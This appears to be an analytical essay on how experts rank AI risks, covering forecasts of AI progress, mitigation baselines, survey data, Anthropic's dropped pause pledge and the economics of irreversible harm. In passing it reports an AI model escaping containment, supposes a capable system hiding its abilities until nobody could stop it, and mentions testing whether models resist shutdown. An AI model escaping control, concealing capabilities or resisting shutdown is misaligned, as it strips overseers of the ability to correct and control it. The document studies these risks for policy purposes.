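The speed of AI progress is the factual question that affects rankings most. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete alone by how long the same work would take a person. Field writes that this length has doubled about every six months since 2019, and that some analysts think it has doubled every four months since 2024. Going from one-hour to 40-hour tasks requires a little over five doublings, which would take about 32 months at the slower rate and 21 months at the faster one. Whether a risk from highly capable AI falls within a three-year plan could therefore depend on what else has to happen after AI reaches that level, and how quickly.

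Experts disagree even when they have the same data. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how many people revised their forecasts after a METR report in November 2026. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, while many others remained sceptical. Measuring the speed of self-improvement also doesn't show where it will lead. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about its likely outcomes.

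Experts also disagree about whether smaller accidents will warn us before a catastrophe. If they do, governments can concentrate on current harms and change course when the evidence arrives. One interviewee expected self-improvement to be gradual enough for people to see it coming. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly predicts that beliefs about AI risk will converge as the risks become more apparent. But Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, thinks the answers will come too late, and puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

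The OpenAI model that broke out of containment in July 2026 is some evidence for the first view, because people learned about a dangerous ability before any catastrophe. It doesn't refute the second view, because a warning helps only if somebody acts on it in time, and a more capable system might hide its abilities until nobody could stop it. People would learn little about a careful escape from a record of clumsy ones.

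### Disagreements about values

Some people put victims alive today first, while others, like Bostrom, give future people the same weight. This dispute matters less to the ranking than it may seem, because extinction would also kill everyone now alive. People who count only present victims would usually need to think that extinction is very unlikely, or that nobody can do much about it, to rank it near the bottom.

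Rankings can also depend on who is harmed. Suppose biased hiring software costs 100,000 poor applicants $1,000 each, while scams cost a million better-off people $150 each. The scams do more damage, $150 million compared with $100 million. But if a dollar lost by a poor person counts double, the hiring software ranks first, with the equivalent of $200 million in damage. Some people would rank it first even without that adjustment, because they consider discrimination wrong in itself.

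In the UCL survey, a large majority of researchers worried that AI would harm some people more than others. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8% compared with 4%). That could reflect different values, but women may also know more about how often biased systems harm people, in which case the disagreement would be partly about facts.

### Observed harm and argument

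Experts who agree on facts and values can still disagree about what qualifies as good evidence. Researchers can count the victims of fraud and discrimination, but the case for extinction risk rests largely on reasoning about systems that don't exist yet.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a sceptical position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously, and reject treating it like a separate species. If the comparison holds, we can learn about AI's dangers from the history of other technologies. Academics in Field's interviews were cautious for another reason, which was AI's long record of unfulfilled promises.

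People who worry about extinction reply that it can't leave a record for anyone to study afterwards. A ranking that counts only observed harms gives every unprecedented risk a zero, including an engineered pandemic. But if any plausible-sounding argument is accepted, risks can rise in the ranking because someone has imagined a vivid scenario for them. A reasonable compromise is to break the argument into steps and test as many as possible. Researchers can't observe an AI takeover, but they can test whether current models resist being switched off, or whether a chatbot helps novices with laboratory work. People will still disagree about how far to extrapolate from these results to future models.

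### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics object to ranking catastrophe first on practical grounds. *Scientific American* reported their belief that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts society from discussing, researching and regulating the harms AI already does, such as discrimination and violations of privacy and labour rights. O'Donovan and colleagues likewise want policymakers to work on risks that are already a clear concern instead of speculating about future ones.

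Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Their three experiments, with 10,800 participants, used news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. People were also much more worried about immediate harms than about existential risks.

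The UCL survey offers similar evidence. Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named privacy as a worry, compared with 2% of those who did not, so expecting very powerful AI had evidently not stopped researchers from worrying about privacy.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry. But the critics are also talking about research and regulation, which neither result covers. A parliament has limited days for debate, and a regulator with ten inspectors can't send all of them to check both hiring software and virus-screening filters. People who prioritise catastrophe can reply that some measures help with both kinds of risk, such as making companies test their models and report accidents. That is true of those measures, but a grant for research on engineered pathogens doesn't help a job applicant rejected by biased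 software.

### Which disputes could data settle?

Experts disagree about whether concern over catastrophic AI risk takes attention and money away from present harms, but this is one of the easier disputes to settle. Researchers could compare grants, parliamentary hearings and regulators' staffing before and after catastrophic risk became prominent. They would need to check whether spending on present harms fell below its earlier trend, rather than whether its share of the budget fell, because a smaller share of a growing budget can still be more money.

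Data should also settle much of the argument about automated research. Companies can measure how much faster a team works with AI than without it, and whether each generation of models shortens the time it takes to build the next. They would have to separate AI's contribution from the effect of buying more computers. There is already some evidence. Field reports that, since the interviews, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has built a system that changes a model's code, trains the model, decides whether to keep the change and then starts again.

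The dispute over warnings is harder to settle. More incidents would show that some dangerous abilities can be detected early, but not that all of them can. Only a catastrophe without warning would prove the pessimists right, and that proof would come too late to be of much use.

No survey can establish how much future people or equality should count. But researchers could ask experts for their estimates and their values separately, then recalculate each expert's ranking using another expert's values. If the rankings barely changed, most of the disagreement would be about facts, and more research might reduce it. Saeri's question about which risks concerned experts most combined estimates with values, so we can't tell from the answers whether someone who chose power centralisation thought it more likely than others did or thought it worse.

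## Should a risk be left out if it is expected to be mitigated?

An expert may give a risk a low probability because they expect governments to bring it under control, even if it would be very dangerous otherwise. Another expert may give a different risk the same low probability because they think it was never serious. The two risks would rank equally, but the first estimate holds only if someone brings the risk under control. Leaving both off a priority list could therefore be a serious mistake for the first risk, even if it is right for the second.

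### Four baselines

A mitigation baseline is the set of safeguards that an estimate takes for granted. Because "inherent" and "residual" risk depend on which safeguards people have in mind, it helps to separate four baselines. For a pathogen that somebody designs with a chatbot's help, they might look like this:

- No safeguards: the chatbot answers every question, and companies that sell custom DNA send it to anyone.
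- Today's safeguards: existing filters and checks stay in place, and nobody adds more.
- Safeguards expected by default: companies and governments do what they would probably do anyway, such as improving the filters after a near miss.
- Safeguards after a special effort: somebody makes this risk a priority and goes further, for example by persuading most countries to require checks on DNA orders.

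A government considering abolishing its checks on DNA sellers needs to compare the risk under today's safeguards with the risk without them. A funder considering a new project should start from the safeguards expected without the project, because it deserves no credit for improvements that would have happened anyway. These expected safeguards can be weaker than today's if companies are likely to drop some.

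### What the main rankings assume

The Delphi study has the clearest baseline, because Saeri and colleagues ruled out new safeguards in their business-as-usual scenario. That scenario still leaves some room for interpretation. If a company already updates its filters every month, an expert could count next month's update as an existing practice or as a new safeguard.

The AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), didn't tell respondents how much mitigation to assume. None of the three versions of its extinction question mentioned safeguards. A researcher who thinks the chance of extinction would be 50% if nobody acted, but is confident that people will act, might answer 5%, and so might one who thinks the chance is 5% whatever anyone does. Even in the version about humans failing to control AI, respondents had to guess how hard people would try to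 control it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. The survey adapted this question and added the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which points respondents towards a world where nobody steps in. The audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers who had answered the original version. The added word may explain some of the difference, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later. Including the word for a random half of respondents would show how much it affects their answers.

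In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute let forecasters make their own assumptions about safeguards. Some expected that smaller disasters would lead governments to require protective measures before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Their estimates therefore include the effect of rules that may not exist yet.

The National Risk Register is the British government's public list of serious emergencies that could affect the country. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) attributes some changes in the latest edition to government efforts to prevent and deter threats. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials estimate the likelihood of an attack from the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets. Better-defended targets are less vulnerable, so existing defences should lower the estimate. It is less clear whether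 officials also count defences that are planned but not yet built. The register covers cyberattacks, which AI can make easier, but the government assesses AI itself separately as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem like climate change.

The philosopher Toby Ord took another approach in *The Precipice* (2020), giving personal estimates of existential risk that already include the responses Ord expects. Ord puts the total chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six, and the chance of one from AI that doesn't share human goals at about one in ten. Ord thinks the total would be about twice as high, or one in three, if humanity carried on with business as usual, and lower than one in six if people did better than expected.

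*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are meant only to show the right order of magnitude. A doubling is much less than an order of magnitude, so the gap between one in six and one in three is best read as a rough judgement that human effort matters a lot. Ord also doubles only the total, so readers can't tell how the individual risks would rank without the expected responses.

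| Estimates | Baseline | How clear is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, business as usual | Today's safeguards | Stated in the question |
| Saeri and colleagues, pragmatic mitigations | Between default safeguards and a special effort | Experts had to imagine the measures |
| LEAP | Probably safeguards expected by default | Left unsaid; the questions specify only AI progress |
| AI Impacts survey | Probably safeguards expected by default | Left unsaid |
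| UK National Risk Register | Apparently today's safeguards | Implied by the method |
| Ord | Safeguards expected by default | Stated by Ord |

None of these estimates describes a world without safeguards, so they can't show how much existing safeguards reduce risk, or how much risk would return without them.

### The Delphi results with added safeguards

The Delphi study's second scenario adds "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. The table shows the chance of catastrophe by 2030 under both scenarios for six of the 24 domains. The business-as-usual figures for misalignment and environmental harm are approximate.

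| Domain | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall in points | Fall as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| Misalignment | 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 | 29% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |

The added safeguards change the ranking. Environmental harm is now tied with dangerous capabilities and weapons at 12%. Inequality and unemployment is now tied with power centralisation at 11%. Every domain stays at 5% or more, but competitive dynamics, which tied for first on mean severity under business as usual, ends up only slightly above that. A regulator who dealt only with risks of 10% or more would have 18 domains to work on under business as usual and five with the added safeguards.

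Dropping competitive dynamics because of that 7% would still be a mistake. The second scenario assumes that developers and governments make a reasonable effort, and a race between developers is one of the main reasons they might not. Much of the fall could come from assuming that the race doesn't prevent this effort. Saeri and colleagues add that competition tempts developers to lobby for weaker regulation, so it could weaken both the developers' safeguards and the government's.

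The experts' comments suggest why some other risks stay high. One wrote that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which makes their power hard to reverse by technical means. Another expected large models and data centres to keep consuming energy. Filters and safety tests do little about either problem. Saeri and colleagues think competition policy and labour protections are better suited to addressing the concentration of power and wealth.

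### Tractability or headroom?

Saeri and colleagues warn that their data can't show whether the risks with the largest falls are the easiest to reduce. Experts may have thought that a given effort would reduce these risks more than others, or they may have known of safeguards already on the way. The larger falls may also partly reflect higher starting points, since a fall of 10 percentage points is possible from 21.5% but not from 8%.

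Expressing each fall as a share of the starting figure removes some of the headroom effect. These shares, shown in the last column of the table, range from 29% for environmental harm to 58% for competitive dynamics. They would all be equal if safeguards cut every risk by the same proportion, so experts may have thought some risks were easier to reduce than others. The evidence for this is weak because the averages are uncertain and different experts rated each domain.

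The experts may also have had different policies in mind. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they thought that a specific budget, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on a number whose practical meaning was unclear. In an earlier trial, six experts took "pragmatic mitigations" to mean realistic measures for the near future, which still covers many policies. One panellist who rated toxic content imagined stronger filters, labels on synthetic media and pressure from advertisers. One who rated discrimination imagined bias audits, more diverse training data and human oversight. Even when rating the same risk, an expert who pictured binding rules could give a much lower figure than one who pictured voluntary codes, although they agreed about everything else.

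MIT's *Severity Rankings*, an interactive page, orders the risks by how much the added safeguards lower their mean severity. This order may not show where effort would do the most good, because the falls ranged only from 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, and the cause of these small differences is unknown. A funder would do better to name one measure at a time, with its cost, and ask experts how much it would reduce each risk.

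### The same two risks under different baselines

Suppose Risk A has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody mitigates it and a 2% chance if somebody does, and there is a 90% chance that somebody will. Risk B has a 6% chance of causing an equally bad catastrophe, and extra effort would reduce that to 5%.

Weighting A by its chance of treatment gives 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. Making the treatment certain would lower A by 1.8 percentage points, to 2%.

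| Basis for the ranking | Risk A | Risk B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treats A | 20% | 6% | A |
| Somebody certainly treats A | 2% | 6% | B |
| A weighted by its chance of treatment | 3.8% | 6% | B |
| Points saved by extra effort | 1.8 | 1 | A |

B is the larger risk on the best available forecast, but extra effort does more good on A. A's treatment is so effective that even a small chance of losing it adds considerably to the risk. Each percentage point added to the chance of treatment lowers A's risk by 0.18 points, so raising that chance from 90% to just under 96% would achieve as much as all the extra work on B.

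The comparison assumes that both efforts cost the same. If it cost twice as much to make A's treatment certain, the same money would save 0.9 points on A and 1 point on B, so B would be slightly better. A funder should also spend the money on B if nobody can influence whether A's treatment happens, however bad A would be without treatment.

### The case for leaving it out

The best argument for leaving out a risk that others will deal with is that effort should go where it adds something. People in effective altruism often compare causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good comes from solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources. Multiplying the three gives the good done per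 extra dollar.

Suppose a risk has an expected harm of 10,000 deaths, and every 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of the problem, saving 10 lives. If others already spend $100 million a year on it, an extra $1 million is a 1% increase and saves 10 lives. If they spend only $10 million, the same sum is a 10% increase and saves about 100. The risk is equally important and tractable in both cases, but the extra money does ten times as much good when others spend less.

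The same reasoning applies to money that others are about to spend. If several governments are going to fund protection against engineered pathogens next year, a small foundation might achieve more by helping victims of fraud. Ten foundations that each ranked the risks as if nobody else would act might all pay for the same work on pathogens.

But ten foundations can also make the opposite mistake, if each leaves the pathogen out because it expects the other nine to act. Neglectedness is a useful criterion only if a foundation knows what others are really doing, so it should ask for their budgets and signed grants before relying on them. This is particularly important for extinction risks. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes an argument that people may be poorly equipped to recognise or plan for such risks, which would make human survival "a good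 requiring deliberate policies to protect". If so, the safeguards expected by default may be weaker than those for familiar problems like fraud, where victims complain and banks lose money.

The formula can also underrate a risk like A. People usually apply it on the assumption that extra effort achieves less as more people join in. That assumption is reasonable for a large research field but works badly for a safeguard that either exists or doesn't, such as a law two votes short of a majority, because the last bit of effort can be worth more than all the effort before it.

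If a risk is already being addressed, that is a reason to spend less on it, which is different from dropping it from the list. The UK government's *Factsheet 2 National Security Risk Assessment* makes this distinction, explaining that a higher priority doesn't automatically bring more resources because some capabilities are already well funded and some cost more than others. A risk can stay at the top of such a list for years without needing new money, as long as somebody checks that the existing protection still works.

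### When the ranking causes the mitigation

A risk may come under control only because people ranked it high. The year-2000 bug is the usual example. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared the programs would mistake 2000 for 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent enormous sums on repairs, and there were few serious failures when the date arrived. Some people concluded that the danger had been a myth. Many of the engineers replied that little went wrong because they had fixed the problem.

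Forecasts like this are self-defeating because the warning leads people to act, and their action stops the forecast from coming true. They are also hard to judge afterwards, because the predicted harm can fail to appear after either a successful warning or a false alarm. Sceptics of the year-2000 bug repairs point out that countries that prepared much less also had few failures. Defenders answer that those countries depended less on computers or used software that others had already repaired. Some of the repairs were probably essential and others a waste of money.

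The effect can make it impossible to rank a risk consistently. Suppose A has a 90% chance of treatment only because it is on the priority list, and that chance would fall to 50% if A were removed. While A is on the list, its risk is 3.8%, less than B's 6%, so there seems to be good reason to remove it. But removing it would raise its risk to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%, which is a good reason to put it back. A's risk exceeds B's whenever the chance of treatment is below about 78%.

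The solution is to report three estimates separately: a 20% risk without treatment, a 2% risk with it, and a 90% chance that the treatment happens. The first two stay the same whether or not the risk is listed. The third should come with a reason, so that readers can see whether the treatment depends on the risk staying on the list. LEAP's forecasters would have given policymakers more useful information if they had split their estimates this way. A minister who reads that the chance of an AI catastrophe is low may see no need for new rules, even though some forecasters gave a low figure because they expected ministers to introduce them.

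A high place on the list doesn't guarantee mitigation, though. The British government ranked pandemic flu among its leading risks long before Covid-19. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* describes the worst case that officials planned for, in which half the population fell ill and about 840,000 people died. Officials did not expect to contain such an outbreak. The public inquiry into Covid-19 found that they had therefore planned to cope with the effects of the disease without considering how to suppress it.

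In that case an estimate without mitigation encouraged fatalism. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that officials assess a wider range of scenarios, consider how to prevent or reduce an emergency as well as handle its consequences, and take account of what the country can do. For AI risks, this would mean publishing estimates with and without safeguards side by side, so that readers who see a frightening number also get some idea of what would lower it.

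### When companies withdraw their promises

Expected safeguards may also never arrive, or may disappear. In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy defined levels of AI capability and the protection each level would require. The company would stop training more powerful models if capabilities advanced faster than it could put that protection in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said this system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

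On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published a third version of the policy without that commitment (Anthropic, 2026). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told *Time* that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry.

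In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some of them concluded that safety promises from any AI company are worthless.

That conclusion goes too far, because a company can drop a written promise and still be careful. In the months after the change, Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and some of LEAP's forecasters took this as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. The company's reason for dropping the pledge also makes some sense. If its rivals would soon have built equally dangerous systems, a pause by Anthropic alone would have reduced the total risk only slightly, and a ranking that relied on the pledge had overestimated its effect from the start. But this is a reason not to count on such promises, because a promise that a company will keep only while its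 competitors do the same is least reliable during a race, when people need it most.

Voluntary promises can also delay the laws that might replace them. Some LEAP forecasters expected governments to be slow to restrict new AI models, partly because companies' own restraint takes the place of government action. If a company then drops its promise, there may be no law to replace it. But governments can surprise forecasters. On June 12, 2026, two days after LEAP's survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models.

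A ranking can allow for broken promises by lowering the chance of treatment. Suppose the 90% estimate for Risk A's treatment assumes that a company keeps its promise. If there is a one-in-five chance that it won't, and no other safeguard would replace the promise, the chance of treatment falls to 0.8 × 90% = 72%. A's risk then rises from 3.8% to about 7%, and A moves back above B. The reduction should be smaller for a safeguard that exists in law, with inspectors and penalties, but some reduction is still needed because parliaments can repeal laws.

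The discount also needs to be kept up to date. The Delphi study's estimates cover five years, but Anthropic issued five dated versions of its policy in the 29 months up to February 2026. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of a review of the British government's methods, recommends reassessing risks when they change instead of at fixed intervals, and responding to any change in the available safeguards. On that principle, anyone whose ranking relied on Anthropic's pledge should have redone that ranking in February 2026, even if their estimate of the danger without safeguards had not changed.

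## Should irreversible harms come first?

If a bank's checks fail and a scammer empties a customer's account, the bank can refund the money and improve the checks, but nobody can bring back people killed by an engineered pathogen after safeguards fail. There are good arguments for dealing with irreversible harms before repairable harms of equal size. However, these arguments support a narrower rule than "irreversible harms first", and they are much stronger for some meanings of "irreversible" than for others.

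### Four meanings of "irreversible"

Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible". For AI risks, it is more useful to ask what makes a harm hard to repair.

Sometimes repair is physically impossible. Extinction is the extreme case, but the same is true of every single death.

Sometimes repair is possible in principle but far too difficult to carry out. The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without asking its developer. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers. To withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the developer would have to find and delete every copy on private computers around the world.

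Other harms are slow to undo. If software read all the X-rays for twenty years, hospitals could train radiologists again, but it would take a long time, especially if nobody were left to teach them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that people have less reason to learn a skill once they expect AI to take it over. The loss of skill can therefore begin before the software is good enough to do the work.

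Some harms remove people's ability to correct mistakes. A lasting authoritarian government could stop people from fixing almost any other harm, from discrimination to pollution. Even the harshest dictatorships have needed people to staff the police and army, and those people could refuse orders or join a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would remove this check. Any claim that such a regime would last forever is a guess, because rulers in all the historical examples still depended on people.

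Reversibility is a matter of degree. According to *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, it depends on whether the effect would fade by itself once people stopped causing it, and whether they could reverse it if they tried.

Published weights do badly on the second condition but may do better on the first, because a model that is dangerous today could become less dangerous once defenders have better tools. Those tools would come too late if somebody had already used the model to make a pathogen.

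A permanent change can be trivial. Cass Sunstein's *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth. Publishing the weights of a harmless model is likewise permanent but unimportant.

### What waiting is worth

The main economic argument dates from 1974, when Arrow and Fisher objected in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that studies of pollution damage treated uncertain effects as certain. In Sunstein's retelling, the authorities must decide whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging. If they preserve it, they can still log it later, but logging can't be undone. The economist Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. A simple comparison of expected benefits favours the irreversible choice too much, because it leaves out what people could do with information that arrives later.

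Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. There is an 80% chance that the model is safe, in which case releasing it gains society 10 units in each of two periods, and a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case releasing it loses society 30 units in each period. Everyone learns whether the model is safe after the first period, even if the company has not released it.

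| Decision | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release for good | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Release now, recall if harmful | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Waiting is worth twice as much as releasing the model permanently, even though permanent release has a positive expected value and would pass a simple cost-benefit test. By waiting, the company gives up an expected gain of 2 in the first period and avoids an expected loss of 6 in the second. If it could recall the model, it would have no reason to wait, even though the model would be just as likely to be harmful.

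Quasi-option value measures what the new information is worth to somebody who waits. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines it as the value of waiting when the decision-maker will learn something, minus the value of waiting when they won't. Waiting is worth 8 if the company will learn something, but only an expected 2 if it won't, because it would then release the model in the second period anyway. The quasi-option value is therefore 8 − 2 = 6, which is the expected loss the company avoids by finding out when not to release.

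Waiting beats releasing now by 4, not by the quasi-option value of 6. Under Traeger's decision rule, the company should release now only if the expected gain exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to release later without learning anything. Here the expected gain is 4 and the other two values total 6 + 2 = 8, so the company should wait, for an advantage of 8 − 4 = 4. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, uses the term for this smaller figure, so anyone who quotes a quasi-option value needs to specify which definition they mean.

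Irreversibility changes the company's decision only if the chance of harm is between one in seven (about 14%) and 25%. In that range, releasing permanently passes the simple test, but the company should still wait. If the chance were lower, releasing permanently would be worth more than waiting, and if it were higher, releasing permanently would fail even the simple test.

In the example, a release is "too costly to undo" if recalling a harmful model would cost more than 10 units. At exactly 10 units, releasing now would be worth 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 8, the same as waiting. The company should therefore release the model if a recall would cost less than that, and wait if it would cost more.

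### A precautionary principle for irreversible harm

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) turned this reasoning into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at an agreed price. For a regulator, buying an option means accepting some extra cost or delay now. Sunstein cites the judge Richard Posner, who argued that modest cuts in greenhouse gas emissions would make it cheaper to stop global warming later if it turned out to be severe.

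A company that keeps its model's weights private during a year of testing preserves the option of releasing them later or not at all. A hospital also preserves an option when it keeps training radiologists while software reads most of its scans. It may never need these radiologists, but it could manage without the software if it had to.

The principle doesn't specify how much to give up to keep options open, and the evidence from environmental economics is thin. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified preserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit people in other countries. A survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa found a much larger effect. The cost of committing now, instead of taking another year to learn, was more than 75% of what respondents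 would pay for the improvements. A regulator can't use either result to work out how much another year of testing an AI model is worth, but the results suggest that the amount varies a lot from case to case.

Sunstein also describes a different reason to care about irreversible loss: some things have no substitute. People who mourn an extinct species don't think any amount of money would make up for it. Somebody could feel the same about a country losing its ability to govern itself. Sunstein stresses that such things are not infinitely valuable and that people trade them off against other things all the time. The lack of a substitute explains why a loss matters to people, but it doesn't determine how much priority the loss should get.

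### Catastrophes without recovery

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) divides risks into endurable ones, from which people can recover or at least cope, and terminal ones, which destroy or permanently cripple their victims. An existential risk is terminal for humanity as a whole. Ord's definition in *The Precipice* is similar, and covers a collapse of civilisation or a global dictatorship as well as extinction, if humanity could never recover from it.

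Suppose one disaster kills 90% of the world's 8 billion people and another kills everyone. The second kills only about 11% more people (8 billion compared with 7.2 billion). But the 800 million survivors of the first could rebuild, and their descendants might live for thousands of centuries. Extinction would prevent those lives. If future people count, the gap between the two disasters could be much larger than the gap between the first disaster and none. The size of that gap depends on the disputed assumptions behind Bostrom's expected-value calculation, particularly whether later risks would have ended humanity anyway.

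Another part of the argument doesn't depend on counting future people. Societies usually learn to control dangers by trial and error. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and engineers fix it. After extinction, nobody would be left to improve the safeguards, so they have to work the first time.

It is harder to say when a bad government is an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers whether to define such a catastrophe by the loss of humanity's potential or by the loss of expected value. If a global dictatorship had only a 10% chance of ever falling, a good future would still be possible, so humanity would arguably keep its potential, but most of the expected value would be lost. Two experts could therefore agree on all the facts about this regime and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

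People can care about the distant future without putting existential risks above everything else. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against focusing on them alone. For example, a treaty that divided the gains from AI unfairly might disadvantage some countries for centuries while leaving humanity's overall prospects fairly good.

### Delay has permanent costs too

The most basic objection to putting irreversible harms first is that nearly every choice is irreversible in some respect. Sunstein points out that a person who spends an afternoon playing tennis can never get that afternoon back. One reply is that the principle concerns only large, lasting changes for the worse, which excludes the tennis example but not the harms of delay. If a regulator holds back a medical AI system for a year, the deaths it would have prevented that year are irreversible too.

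Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this point much further. Considering only people who already exist, he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette. The condition is ordinary ageing and disease, which superintelligence might cure.

Suppose people have 40 years left to live on average, and superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or raise that to 1,400 years. If p is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for p up to 97%. This calculation isn't enough to justify such a risk, because it ignores who gets the extra years and whether a thousandth year is worth as much as a fiftieth. But Bostrom finds that accepting a high chance of catastrophe is often still the best choice in models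 that account for some of these complications.

In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls support for accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent". Bostrom, however, is more cautious than a simple accelerationist. Under many of the assumptions in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best strategy is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom adds in the forum version that choosing the best timeline overall would require considering other important factors, including the effect on existential risk from an impersonal point of view.

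The surgery comparison may also overstate the harm of delay. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, die each year. Even if superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would save more present lives than it lost, provided the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Whether a year's delay could achieve that is debatable, but it is a more useful question than whether delay is safe. A surgical patient can also refuse the operation, whereas a few companies and governments would decide about superintelligence for everyone.

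### Waiting without learning

Delay is worth little if nobody learns from it. In the release example, suppose the chance of discovering the truth after the first period is q. Waiting is then worth 8q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 6q. This is better than releasing the model permanently only if q is more than one in three, so a pause in which nobody studies the model would not be worthwhile.

The case for caution can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces new information. Charlier shows this in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an illustration. If the company could only find out whether its model was harmful by releasing it, waiting would be worth 2 and releasing it permanently would be worth 4.

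Some effects of AI only appear after release, because laboratory tests can't show everything that millions of users will do. But companies can often run a trial that they are able to stop. Suppose a company offers the model through its own servers to a tenth of its users, and the trial reveals what those effects are. The trial is worth 0.2 in the first period and 8 in the second, or 8.2 in total. That is better than waiting and more than twice the value of a permanent release.

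However, the company must actually be able to stop. Sunstein describes a court opinion in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, observed that officials are less likely to abandon a project once it is nearly complete. A company may find it similarly hard to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks rely on. If there were an even chance that it would fail to recall a harmful model, releasing now would be worth only 7, and waiting would again be the better choice.

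Flexibility can also be harmful. A government may want to bind itself because it expects lobbying or short-sightedness to weaken its resolve later. Sunstein calls the benefit of this "precommitment value". People who objected when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause wanted the company to have less flexibility, since a promise to stop is useful mainly when the temptation to continue is strong.

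### Money spent on safeguards

Economists also call an investment irreversible if the money cannot be recovered, and the reasoning that favoured postponing the company's release can then favour postponing a safeguard. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a system for tracking advanced chips, with an even chance of $2 billion in benefits and an even chance of none. Building it now has an expected net value of zero. If the government will learn next year whether the system would work, it could wait and build it only if it would, for an expected gain of $500 million (slightly less after discounting).

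Some economists have argued on these grounds for spending less on cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Fisher, who helped develop the original argument, wrote that it is unclear in the abstract whether the argument favours earlier or later investment in controlling climate change. Sunstein proposes comparing the likelihood and size of the losses on each side, and on that basis favoured greater investment in cutting emissions.

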